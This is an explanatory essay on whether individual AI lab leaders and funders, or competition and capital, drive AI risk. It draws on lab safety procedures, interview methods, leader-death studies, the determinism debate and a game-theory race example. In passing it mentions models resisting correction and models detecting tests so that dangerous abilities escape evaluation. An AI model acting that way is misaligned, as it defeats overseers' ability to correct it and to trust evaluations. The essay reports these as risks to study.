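# How Individual Developers and Funders Shape AI Risk: Evidence from Interviews and Inside Accounts

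## Who makes the decisions about advanced AI, and how outsiders learn of them

AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes large-scale harm through accident, misuse, loss of human control or concentration of power. Misuse includes a criminal getting a model's help to make a pathogen. Loss of control includes a model pursuing an aim of its own and resisting correction. Concentration of power includes a government using AI to shut its opponents out of politics permanently, which can happen without any malfunction. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which draws on more than 100 experts, divides the risks slightly differently, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as damage to the labour market. Companies often use narrower definitions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" only for the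 most severe harms, such as existential threats, and the company deals with other harms under separate rules.

Much of the concern centres on frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, apply the term to five companies, none of them Chinese: xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Several labs say they are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can.

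AI labs have largely written their own safety rules. *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders* (Pillay, 2025), which compares the views of lab leaders, reports that almost every company had internal policies, but that these were not backed by law. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said that year that the people leading the technology had "probably too much" responsibility. Legislators have begun to set rules too. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act used the companies' voluntary frameworks as a foundation.

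### The decisions that raise or lower the risk

At least eight kinds of decision give the people who make them some influence over AI risk. Labs differ in who makes each decision, so the middle column lists only who usually makes it.

| Decision | Who usually holds it | How it bears on risk |
|---|---|---|
| Founding a lab | A few researchers and entrepreneurs | Adds a competitor, possibly a more careful one |
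| Funding a lab | Investors and corporate partners; philanthropists, where the lab or safety group is a non-profit | Sets how much computing power the lab can buy, and what it owes in return |
| Choosing what to research | Chief scientist and research leads, within the chief executive's budget | Divides people and computers between more capable models and safer ones |
| Hiring | Chief executive and research leads, though the candidate can refuse | Moves scarce skill towards one lab, or away from independent work |
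| Releasing or withholding a model | Chief executive, on advice from safety staff; the board can sometimes overrule | Decides who can use a dangerous ability, and when |
| Setting and waiving safeguards | Chief executive and senior safety staff, with the board approving some changes | Fixes how much danger the company will accept |
| Choosing customers | Chief executive and commercial staff; ministers, through export controls | Puts the model in the hands of some armies, agencies and firms and not others |
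| Lobbying | Chief executives, investors and political donors, with ministers and legislators on the receiving end | Shapes the rules for every lab at once |

Most of these rows involve funding. A funder is anyone whose money makes AI work or AI safety work possible, whether an investor, a corporate partner, a philanthropist or a political donor. Early on, a single funder's support can matter a great deal. The writer Jasmine Sun told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that interviews people working on AI, that Luke Nosek of the venture firm Founders Fund backed DeepMind when other investors thought the idea was crazy. A mature lab needs more money than any single backer can supply. One startup founder whom Field and colleagues interviewed said it needs another $20 billion every year.

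Safeguards also cost money. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, computing power the company could otherwise use for research or customers. Whoever controls the computing budget therefore has some say in safety decisions, whatever their formal role.

Of the decisions about advanced AI, release is the best documented publicly, because OpenAI and Anthropic both publish their procedures. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, staff run automated tests on each new frontier model and report the results to a Safety Advisory Group. The group judges whether the model has crossed a danger threshold in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity or in AI self-improvement. It then assesses the planned safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive,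 or a designee, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The same leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and can act without the group, which has no power to "filibuster".

OpenAI's board may reverse the decision. The board has a Safety and Security Committee for oversight, and in 2024 OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* named Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as the committee's chair. The details may have changed since. Constantin reported that by August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework after its Astra model came close to the "critical" threshold for cyber capability.

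At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, approve a Risk Report every three to six months and make the final decision on whether the related development and deployment plans go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk (roughly, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose), the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve it as well. In April 2026, the company also let the Trust request outside review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers, according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026).

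The people who apply these rules also have most of the say in changing them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the scaling officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. In the first version of the policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, according to GovAI. Since February 2026, it has declined to promise that it will follow its strictest recommendations no matter what competitors do.

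Apart from Anthropic's scaling officer, who also reviews major contracts, safety staff at the two companies mostly advise, but they have inside knowledge. Anthropic has committed to showing unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, who could then notice if the public version misleads, and to accepting anonymous complaints about breaches of the policy. Ministers and officials influence the labs from outside through statutes, export controls and government purchasing. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate governance framework to explain how its practices correspond to the California and EU rules (OpenAI, 2026).

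All of this concerns formal authority. Published procedures don't show how often a chief executive overrides the advisers or whose objections are heard. Even simple facts can be hard to confirm. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. The team assessed catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained. To learn more, outsiders need to hear from someone who was there.

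### Kinds of inside account

An inside account is evidence from people who were present, such as interviews, fieldwork, memoirs, testimony, and private notes and messages. These accounts are worth collecting partly because much of what matters is never written down. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of 17 interviews from 2023 and 2024 with AI safety specialists, the interviewer says that many ideas in the field exist only "in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations".

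Those were semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer brings a list of topics but can follow up on the answers. The study by Field and colleagues is a fairly typical example of how researchers turn such interviews into data. They invited 182 researchers, and 25 accepted. Seven came from a literature search, eight from conference workshops, and ten from professional contacts and snowball recruitment, in which participants suggest others. Snowballing reaches people who would ignore a stranger's email, but friends tend to think alike, so the interviewers asked for names of people who might disagree. Each conversation lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The team recorded and transcribed the conversations, replaced names with pseudonyms, and let participants review their quotations before publication.

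The researcher then codes the transcripts, which means labelling passages by theme. A remark that releasing a model would help rivals, for example, might be labelled "preserving competitive advantage". Related labels are then grouped under a broader heading. Field developed the labels from the transcripts, not from a list drawn up in advance, and worked alone, so there is no measure of whether a second reader would have labelled the passages the same way. The team had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, sort participants into camps for the charts, although Anthropic is one of the five companies their definition covers.

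Counts from coded interviews can be misleading. If seven of 17 interviewees raised a worry, the other ten may disagree with it, or the subject may never have come up in their interviews.

Ethnographers study a group by spending months among its members and recording what they do and say, which lets them compare what people profess with how they behave. Few outsiders get that kind of access to a frontier lab. Sun, who lives in San Francisco and calls her work an "anthropology of disruption", takes a looser approach. She goes to parties and has interviewed lab researchers off the record, for an hour at a time, about their hopes and fears.

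Strictly, "off the record" means that a reporter may learn from a conversation but may not publish it. Under the related Chatham House Rule, a listener may repeat what people said but may not reveal who said it. People use these terms loosely, so it is best to agree on the conditions beforehand. Sun recounted several such remarks to 80,000 Hours without naming the speakers. This arrangement encourages candour but prevents readers from checking the remarks with the speakers.

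Investigative reporters rely on anonymous sources too, though they publish what the sources tell them. A careful reporter knows who each source is, looks for a second person or a document to confirm the story, and asks the company for comment before publishing. A former employee who has signed a promise not to criticise the company has a reason to stay quiet. Anthropic commits not to impose such promises in a way that could discourage people from raising safety concerns in public.

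Biographers work more slowly, often with the subject's cooperation, as Sebastian Mallaby did for his biography of Hassabis. A subject who cooperates can share private memories and papers, but also gets a chance to shape the story.

Court evidence is different because witnesses do not control what they are asked or which of their documents are disclosed. In an American civil suit, each side can demand relevant emails, messages and notes from the other, a process called discovery. Witnesses testify under oath, face penalties for lying, and answer questions from the opposing lawyer. Exhibits, the documents that lawyers put before the court, often date from the time of the events, when the writers did not expect strangers to read them. But lawyers pick exhibits to win a case, and a trial such as the one in 2026 over Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI covers only matters relevant to the legal claims.

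Technical analysis is the study of AI systems themselves, through tests, benchmarks, safety evaluations and inspection of their workings. It can establish that a model helps with a cyberattack, but not who knew that before launch or why they went ahead. Models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release. Outside evaluators are beginning to combine technical analysis with evidence from employees. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* set out terms for four evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to work on site, with provision for discussions with employees.

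### What difference one person makes

A person can make a decision without changing the outcome. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without a given person or act. If someone calls an ambulance after a street accident while ten bystanders are already calling, the ambulance arrives at the same time either way, so the call has almost no counterfactual impact. If nobody else is there, the same call might save a life. Estimating the impact of a lab's founder means comparing what happened with a world in which somebody else founded a similar lab, perhaps three years later, perhaps with less interest in safety. Nobody can observe that world, so every estimate of a founder's impact is an inference.

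Close observers of the labs disagree about what drives their decisions. Sun argues that so few people build frontier AI that their personal beliefs help to predict the big decisions. Others attribute these decisions to competition and capital, because each developer becomes less careful when it expects its rivals to do the same, which is known as a race dynamic. Helen Toner of Georgetown University told Pillay that AI teams had repeatedly skipped steps to launch before a competitor. The extreme form of this view is technological determinism, the belief that a technology's course is fixed in advance. A third view is that the leaders and their rivals are all acting on ideas from the same intellectual circle, which donors paid to build up. The disagreement is partly about whether the leading labs would have existed without their founders and first backers, whether a leader's character changes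 safety decisions when money is at stake, and whether employees can make a company change course. It is also about what evidence is needed, because someone who thinks competition explains nearly everything has little reason to spend months interviewing researchers, while someone who thinks beliefs matter has to show that people describe their own beliefs truthfully.

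## The view that a few people's beliefs decide

Jasmine Sun, a writer who interviews lab researchers in San Francisco, told 80,000 Hours that very few people build frontier AI, and that labs have offered $100 million pay packages to poach researchers because so few have that much leverage. She argues that scarcity also gives companies freedom. A company that makes the best coding model can refuse some business on principle, while one with many close competitors would lose out to rivals if it did. Her example is Anthropic, which declines to sell to Chinese companies or the Chinese government, although she thinks the market would reward it for selling to them. (Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in 2026 is a similar case.) She concludes that personal beliefs can be "load bearing" for decisions about what gets built and who can buy it, and that knowing the beliefs of the few people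 who decide is "pretty predictive" of some of those decisions.

That "some" matters. Sun does not say that a chief executive could stop AI, or that beliefs explain everything a lab does.

But the argument is incomplete unless lab leaders differ from the people who would otherwise hold their jobs. Power and room to manoeuvre make a leader's decision important, but the leader has little counterfactual impact if the likely replacement would have decided the same way. If any plausible head of Anthropic would refuse Chinese customers, Dario Amodei's particular beliefs explain very little about that decision.

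Scarcity can also limit leaders' power, because executives have to keep researchers happy when any lab would hire them. Sun herself says that an executive who cares little about safety might pretend to care, because many of the best researchers do. In that case, the beliefs that matter are those of a few hundred employees, and outsiders who predict decisions from the chief executive's speeches will sometimes be wrong.

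### The founders' own version

The founders of OpenAI made much the same argument to each other in private. *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation of emails released mainly through Elon Musk's lawsuit, includes a message Sam Altman sent to Musk in May 2015. Altman thought humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". A month later he proposed that a foundation should own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar, Dustin Moskovitz and Altman would govern the foundation, and "the 5 of us would decide" how to use the technology when the right use wasn't obvious.

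Much of the worry was about Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, which Google had bought. According to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, Musk wrote in 2016 that a DeepMind victory would be really bad because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In a December 2018 email published by Tech Emails, he told Altman that "humanity's future is in the hands of Demis". Two other OpenAI founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, applied the same reasoning to Musk. They wrote that they shared his fear of an "AGI dictatorship", so it would be a bad idea to create a structure in which he could become a dictator. They also told Altman that they could not understand why he cared so much about the title of chief executive. All four men thought it mattered who controlled AGI, but they disagreed about whom to trust.

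Sun calls Anthropic's existence "a bet on this thesis". Amodei, a co-founder, expressed a similar view in 2025, when he said that "almost every decision I make is balanced on the edge of a knife", as Pillay reported. Building too fast could mean humanity loses control of AI, and building too slowly could mean "the authoritarian countries could win". He is concerned with which countries lead, as well as which companies. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also thinks control matters, but he concludes that developers should spread the technology widely, partly through open-source models, so that no single company or government holds it.

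The emails are good evidence of what the founders believed, since they were writing to each other and not to the public, although Altman was also courting Musk's support. They are weak evidence that the founders were right, because someone who wants to build AGI has a motive to think it will be safer in his own hands. Altman's first email is also partly determinist, since he assumed that somebody would build AI and that the only open question was who. If competition makes all builders behave alike, who builds it matters much less than he supposed.

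### The early internet as a test

For a historical example, Sun goes back to the origins of the internet. She credits a researcher at Stanford and another at DARPA, the US defence research agency. They were Vint Cerf and Bob Kahn, who designed TCP/IP, the rules that computers on the internet follow to exchange data. Sun says the people who built the early internet believed that networks in different countries and institutions should be able to connect, and everyone still uses the open design that resulted. (Her more recent example is Luke Nosek's early backing of DeepMind.)

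Cerf and Kahn had serious rivals. Russell (2013) recounts in *The Internet That Wasn't* that IBM and the European telephone monopolies favoured "virtual circuits", which, like a telephone call, set up a connection before any data moves. IBM launched its own network architecture in 1974, and the international telephone standards committee published a virtual-circuit standard, X.25, two years later. In France, Louis Pouzin's Cyclades project used datagrams, packets that travel separately with no connection between sender and receiver. Cerf and Kahn drew on Pouzin's design. In 1977 an international committee began work on Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a complete set of network standards, and by the mid-1980s its worldwide adoption looked inevitable. The Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015) makes the stronger claim that the governments of almost every country actively opposed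 the internet as a non-standard American technology. Even the US Commerce Department ordered federal agencies to buy OSI-compliant computers after August 1990.

OSI lost largely because it was slow. Anyone interested could take part, so hundreds of engineers argued in committee over details as small as the difference between "you will comply" and "you should comply". IBM's delegates skilfully steered the talks to suit IBM. When the computer scientists and the telephone engineers could not agree whether to use datagrams or virtual circuits, they put both into the standard, which made it bigger and more complicated. Meanwhile, American defence agencies paid researchers to build TCP/IP into popular operating systems such as Unix, and on 1 January 1983 DARPA stopped supporting the older protocol, so its contractors had to switch or lose their connection. The internet engineer Noel Chiappa (2013),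 in *OSI*, thought Russell's history was accurate but would have given more weight to this head start, since a network with more users is more useful to join.

Pouzin is a difficult case for Sun's view. He held much the same technical convictions as Cerf, and held them earlier, but he publicly criticised the French telephone authority, and the government withdrew his funding between 1975 and 1978. OSI's founders believed in openness too. The British proposal that began the project called for "open working" in place of closed systems, partly to let smaller firms compete with IBM and the telephone monopolies. Paul Baran in the United States and Donald Davies in England independently invented packet switching, the underlying idea of cutting messages into blocks. Without Cerf and Kahn, the world might well have ended up with an open network anyway, perhaps a later and clumsier one, or with one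 the telephone companies controlled.

So I think the story supports a narrow claim, that a few people can set a technology's design while it is still small and a patient funder shields them from competitors. I don't think it shows that two men's belief in openness gave the world an open internet. The freedom those few people have does not last. In 1992, when several leaders of the internet's own standards bodies recommended considering some OSI protocols, hundreds of engineers protested and forced the leaders out.

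### What happens when leaders die or change jobs

Single cases like these can't settle how much leaders matter, so economists have looked for changes of leader that happen by chance.

In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) used the deaths of national leaders to test whether leaders affect economic growth. Ordinary changes of leader are poor evidence, since voters tend to remove governments in recessions and the economy might have recovered anyway, but a heart attack or a plane crash comes at a more or less random time. From a dataset of 1,108 leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, Jones and Olken took 57 who died in office of natural causes or in accidents. They left out assassinations, which might be a response to conditions in the country. They compared average economic growth in the five years before each death with growth in the five years after.

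If leaders made no difference, growth would change across these deaths only as much as it normally fluctuates. Jones and Olken measured this with a ratio, J, which averages the squared changes in growth and divides them by the size that ordinary fluctuations would produce. J should be about 1 if leaders are irrelevant, and it came out at 1.312. Assuming that a leader's quality is unrelated to the predecessor's, the effect of a leader one standard deviation better than average is

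θ = σ × √((J − 1) / T)

where σ is the normal variation in annual growth (0.060) and T is the number of years on each side (5). That gives about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year, which is a lot. As a check, they pretended that the deaths had happened five or six years earlier, and the effect disappeared.

On average, growth neither rose nor fell after a leader died, because some countries had lost a good leader and others a bad one. In China, growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% afterwards. Leaders' effect on growth was concentrated among autocrats, at about 2.1 percentage points, and was especially strong where no political parties existed. Jones and Olken detected no effect for democratic leaders. They concluded that leaders matter when institutions are weak.

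Easterly and Pennings did not find that pattern in *Leader Value Added*. They estimated individual leaders' contributions to growth and found that few were statistically significant, and that leaders in non-democratic countries were no more likely to have significant ones. Both results can be true, because leaders as a group can have a detectable effect even when the data are too noisy to tell which leaders were good. But it is hard to credit or blame a particular leader, and Easterly and Pennings found that the obvious measure, average growth during a leader's time in office, was largely useless for doing so.

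Companies are a closer comparison with AI labs. In *Managing with Style*, Bertrand and Schoar (2003) followed about 500 top executives who had each worked for at least two large American firms, to see whether the executives kept their management habits when they changed firms. After accounting for the firm, the year and conditions such as cash flow, the study measured how much more of the variation in company policy could be explained by adding the executives' identities. The share explained rose from 25% to 36% for the number of acquisitions, and from 78% to 83% for research spending. The average gain was a little over four percentage points. Bertrand and Schoar did not claim to have shown cause and effect, since a board that already wants to expand may choose an executive who favors expansion.

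Later studies cast doubt on this result. Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial "style"*, tried to replicate it and generally found weaker effects. When they randomly assigned managers to firms, the results were about as strong as those from the real assignments, which suggests that much of the apparent effect came from the statistical method. Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, found no unusual policy changes after chief executives left for reasons unrelated to company policy, but they did find large changes after other departures. Boards of established companies often seem to decide that they want a change and then pick someone to carry it out.

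Founders of young companies seem to matter more. *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (2022) examines the deaths of nearly 1,500 entrepreneurs and estimates an average effect on sales of about 60% at larger startups. An earlier paper by Becker and Hvide (2015), *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?*, reported that the effects appeared stronger in industries with more educated workers and more research spending, which describes AI well. Early employees can also be hard to replace. Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues (2023), in *Early Joiners and Startup Performance*, found that the death of an employee who had joined in a startup's first year reduced its revenue and employment for at least ten years, while losing a later recruit did little lasting damage.

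All of this research on startups measures how well a company does. A founder's death can wreck sales because the founder was a brilliant engineer or knew all the customers. That doesn't show that the founder's moral or political beliefs guided the company's decisions, as Sun's argument requires.

### Leaders who skip the usual selection

In the 2011 dissertation *The paths of glory*, the political scientist Gautam Mukunda proposes an account of when leaders are replaceable. Most organisations filter their leaders. Candidates work their way up for years, and the process removes unusual ones, so the winner closely resembles the runners-up. An unfiltered leader reaches the top by some other route and may be very different from the other candidates. If such a leader also faces weak constraints, the effect can be very large, whether good or terrible.

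Mukunda measures a leader's impact against what the most likely alternative would have done, according to Big Think's *Measuring Lincoln*. Sun's argument lacks this comparison. Such a comparison can make a famous leader look unimportant. Jack Welch was an enormously successful chief executive of General Electric, but the company chose managers so well that the next candidate would probably have done very well too.

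To test the theory, Mukunda sorted American presidents by whether they had spent at least eight years in national politics before taking office, and compared the groups using historians' rankings. He called those with less experience "unfiltered". *Does experience really count for leaders?* (Whitford and Elkind, 2012) reports that seven of the ten best presidents were unfiltered, including Lincoln and Washington, and so were eight of the ten worst. Mukunda told Koch (2012), for *The making of a stellar president*, that about half of American presidents are unfiltered, so chance alone would put about ten of them in those twenty places, rather than fifteen.

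That is suggestive, but the sample is small, and the result depends on a ranking that Whitford and Elkind thought some readers would question. The evidence from outside democratic politics is even weaker. Mukunda examined eight dictators, officers, business leaders and scientists whom people already considered highly consequential, and found that all eight were unfiltered. Because he chose people known for their impact, we can't learn from his study how many unfiltered leaders changed little.

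### How well the labs fit

Founders run an unusually large share of the leading AI companies. In 2025, when Pillay compared the views of the industry's leaders, founders headed all five companies that Field and colleagues count as frontier labs. None of these founders had to rise through an existing company to get the job. Whitford and Elkind cite venture capitalists' vetting of entrepreneurs as an example of a loose filter, so under Mukunda's theory most of these men would count as unfiltered, and some extreme results would be likely.

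The internal checks on them also look fairly weak. Safety staff mostly advise. Boards have some formal power over chief executives, so the companies are some way from autocracy, but that power has little effect if directors are reluctant to overrule a founder.

Leaders should also have larger effects because the field is new. *Managerial Style and Attention*, a theoretical paper by Dessein and Santos, argues that managers in complex environments focus their limited attention in ways that magnify small differences in expertise. A former safety researcher and a former salesman might therefore run the same lab very differently, each focusing on the problems they understand best.

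Other features suggest that the leaders' beliefs matter less. The labs depend on outsiders' money, and they have close rivals, staff who can easily leave and, increasingly, laws to obey. Google DeepMind also belongs to a large corporation, so Hassabis has superiors. The leaders may also be less distinctive than they appear. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed a statement in May 2023 saying that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Replacing one of them might change little if the successor came from the same circle and shared that belief.

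How much a leader's beliefs matter probably depends on the decision. Jones and Olken found that the deaths of autocrats were followed by substantial changes in inflation, while the evidence on fiscal and trade policy was ambiguous. A lab's chief executive can choose a customer or delay a release, but has much less control over how fast the whole industry moves. A leader's beliefs could therefore make one company noticeably safer without much changing the overall level of AI risk.

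Mukunda's advice on when to choose an unfiltered leader doesn't apply well to AI. In *Gautam Mukunda of Harvard explains the secret to being a better leader*, he recommends the gamble when an organisation is desperate, or when losses are limited and gains potentially infinite, as in venture capital. An investor in an AI lab can lose only the investment, but if the lab causes a catastrophe, most of the losses fall on people who never agreed to the risk.

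### What would count against the view

If a few people's beliefs decide what a lab does, a lab that loses its leader through illness or accident should change its safeguards, customers or research priorities more than it does in an ordinary year. Such a loss would be a better test than a dismissal, because a board may dismiss a leader in order to change course. A single case would be weak evidence, and with so few labs, it would take many years to collect enough.

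If this view is right, labs under similar commercial pressure should also make different choices, in line with what their leaders believed beforehand. The decisions that lose a lab money are the most informative. Sun cites Anthropic's refusal to sell to China because it costs the company revenue, although it may also win the company political support in Washington. If the labs' policies converge as competition gets tougher, whatever their leaders think, then those leaders could act on their beliefs only because their labs had an early lead.

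Sun's claim about prediction is the easiest to check. Someone who has studied the leaders' beliefs could forecast the labs' next decisions, as could someone who knows only the labs' finances and market positions. If Sun is right, the first person's forecasts should be more accurate. Both would have to record their forecasts before the decisions are made, because people can always find a belief that explains a chief executive's decision afterward.

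## The view that competition and capital decide

On this view, a lab's leader matters little because competitors, investors and governments would push anyone in the job the same way. Technological determinists hold the extreme version and doubt that anyone can hold the technology back for long. Structuralists think people could choose differently, but that rivalry, the need to raise money and the interests of states penalize careful choices so heavily that few leaders will make them. They therefore expect better incentives to produce better decisions.

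### The case for determinism

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, put the determinist case strongly. They founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate the whole economy. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. They argue that people can ban one technology and promote another, but that such barriers "only delay the inevitable". They think it is pointless to hope for AI that assists workers instead of replacing them, because AI that replaces workers will be more competitive.

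People who hold this view mainly argue from the fact that inventors who have never heard of each other often invent the same thing at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both worked out how to smelt aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain reportedly ran their first jet engines in March and April 1937. Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a telephone patent on the same day in 1876 that Elisha Gray's lawyer filed papers for a nearly identical design. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later. Before the AI boom, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) reasoned that if inventions converge like this, a rerun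 of history would produce much the same sequence, and inventors would be little more than conduits.

Barnett and colleagues also point to civilisations that developed separately. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found irrigated farms, street grids, currency, tax officials and a standing army, though the two peoples had had no contact for more than 10,000 years.

Countries have restricted nuclear power and human cloning, which is the obvious objection to this view. Barnett and colleagues reply that a technology is easy to give up when it has a good substitute, as nuclear power does in coal and gas. Nuclear weapons have no substitute, and many countries built them. Cloning would take decades or even centuries to give anyone an advantage, so one generation of restraint is weak evidence that it will last. Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery in the early 19th century failed,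 as did American attempts to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s. Barnett and colleagues think AI is more like machinery and encryption, because a country that refused it would quickly fall behind.

Simultaneous invention is good evidence that a particular inventor was unnecessary. Without Bell, the world would have had Gray's telephone. This makes it hard to credit one founder with the existence of powerful AI. But simultaneous invention is much weaker evidence about what whole societies can choose. Hall and Héroult knew the same chemistry and had the same reasons to want cheap aluminium, so their coincidence doesn't show what would have happened if governments had paid for something else. A list of simultaneous inventions also omits everything that was possible but never made.

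### Cases in which people changed course

Luke Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which is trying to build AI models that serve individual users. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago finds that several of the Mechanize essay's examples count against its argument. Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the inventions that separate civilisations share, but the peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on toys and never on carts, although the Maya built a paved road more than sixty miles long. The usual explanation is that they had no suitable draught animals, but Drago replies that they could have used wheelbarrows. Similarly, builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years. *No True Scotland* collects more such cases from premodern societies and asks whether they are relevant to modern technology. They may not be, because a modern state trades with its rivals and spies on them,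 so if it ignores a useful invention it will soon see it used elsewhere.

Renewable energy is a better example. For a long time it couldn't compete with fossil fuels, but governments subsidised it, manufacturers got better at making the equipment as they made more, and it now competes on cost. This undermines the argument about substitutes, because the substitute became competitive only after people had decided to pay for it. Drago thinks AI that assists workers could follow the same path. Barnett and colleagues reply that a cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, while a factory can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. Drago concedes that he can't guarantee his alternative will work.

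He also complains that the theory is unfalsifiable. If a technology arrives late, or never, a determinist can say that its advantage can't have been decisive. And he calls inevitability a recruiting tactic, saying that Mechanize needs scarce engineers to believe in it. The essay does end with a job advertisement for people who want to "help accelerate the inevitable". The phrase is consistent, since it makes sense to hurry along something good even if it is inevitable. But Mechanize has a commercial reason to find determinism convincing, and Drago's company has one to reject it.

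Even if determinists are right about which technologies people will develop, a few people can still change how much harm those technologies do. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Nobody knows whether his superiors would have launched a counterattack if he had reported the missiles as real, but he removed that risk.

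AI risk is similar in this respect. Two worlds could both end up with a fully automated economy, one after a catastrophe and the other without one. Which one we get may depend on how well developers understand a system before they release it, and on who controls it. So a delay, which Barnett and colleagues treat as almost worthless, might be worth a great deal if researchers used the time to make AI safer. They would reply that delay would also harm people by postponing medical cures. That is a fair point, but weighing the harms of delay against its benefits assumes that people can affect the timing.

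### Structural risk

The idea of structural risk comes from *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019). At the time, analysts mostly sorted AI risks into accidents and misuse. Both categories focus attention on the last step before the harm, so the natural remedies are to make engineers more careful or keep the technology away from criminals. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assumed that in many situations the risk would stay about the same even if one person behaved differently. They suggest that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off.

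They illustrate this with Europe's railways before the First World War. Interlocking timetables meant that a government had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all. On one reading, which historians still dispute, this helped turn mainly defensive decisions into a general war. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. AI might have a comparable effect on nuclear deterrence. If it made submarines and mobile missile launchers easier to find, a government afraid of losing its weapons might escalate early in a crisis.

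Existing pressures can also make AI more dangerous. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. Commentators had at first blamed the car's vision system. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

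Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the case to show that hiring better engineers would not have been enough. It also shows that a structural account of what employees do is compatible with a large role for their boss, whose choices are part of the structure they work in. The chief executive could have told the engineers that a jerky ride wouldn't cost them their jobs. The market pressure would have remained, but he had some control over their fear of closure.

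Even on the structural view, something can be done. Within a country, legislators and courts can impose the same safety costs on every company. This is harder between countries because no authority governs them all, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that rivals did agree on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol.

### A race between two labs

An example with invented numbers shows how competition can lead two sensible leaders to a result that neither wants. Two labs each choose whether to take care or to race. The winner gets a prize worth 100, but a disaster leaves both with nothing. The chance of a disaster is 5% if both take care, 12% if one races and 20% if both race. A lab that races alone wins 90% of the time, and if both labs make the same choice, each is equally likely to win.

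A lone racer's expected payoff is the chance of avoiding disaster, times the chance of winning, times the prize: 0.88 × 0.90 × 100 = 79.2. The same calculation gives the other payoffs.

| A lab's expected payoff | Rival takes care | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It takes care | 47.5 | 8.8 |
| It races | 79.2 | 40 |

Racing has the higher expected payoff in both columns, so both labs race. Each then has a lower expected payoff (40 rather than 47.5), and a disaster is four times as likely, than if both had taken care. Both labs would still race if either leader were replaced by someone else who cares only about the prize.

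Now suppose a leader counts a disaster as a loss of D, rather than as merely winning nothing. Against a careful rival, taking care is better when

47.5 − 0.05D > 79.2 − 0.12D, which means D > 453 (approximately).

Against a rival that races, it is better when

8.8 − 0.12D > 40 − 0.20D, which means D > 390.

Above about 453, the leader should take care whatever the rival does. A leader at that threshold thinks a disaster would be about four and a half times as bad as winning would be good. Anyone who takes the possibility of human extinction seriously should be far above it.

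A leader's values affect the risk even in a structural account. If one of the two leaders has a high D and the other cares only about the prize, the risk of disaster falls from 20% to 12%. It falls to 5% only if both have a high D. When only one does, that leader's lab wins just one time in ten, and its investors may leave or its board may look for a new chief executive. Over several rounds, competition could fill the industry with leaders who don't worry much about disaster, even if it never changed anyone's mind.

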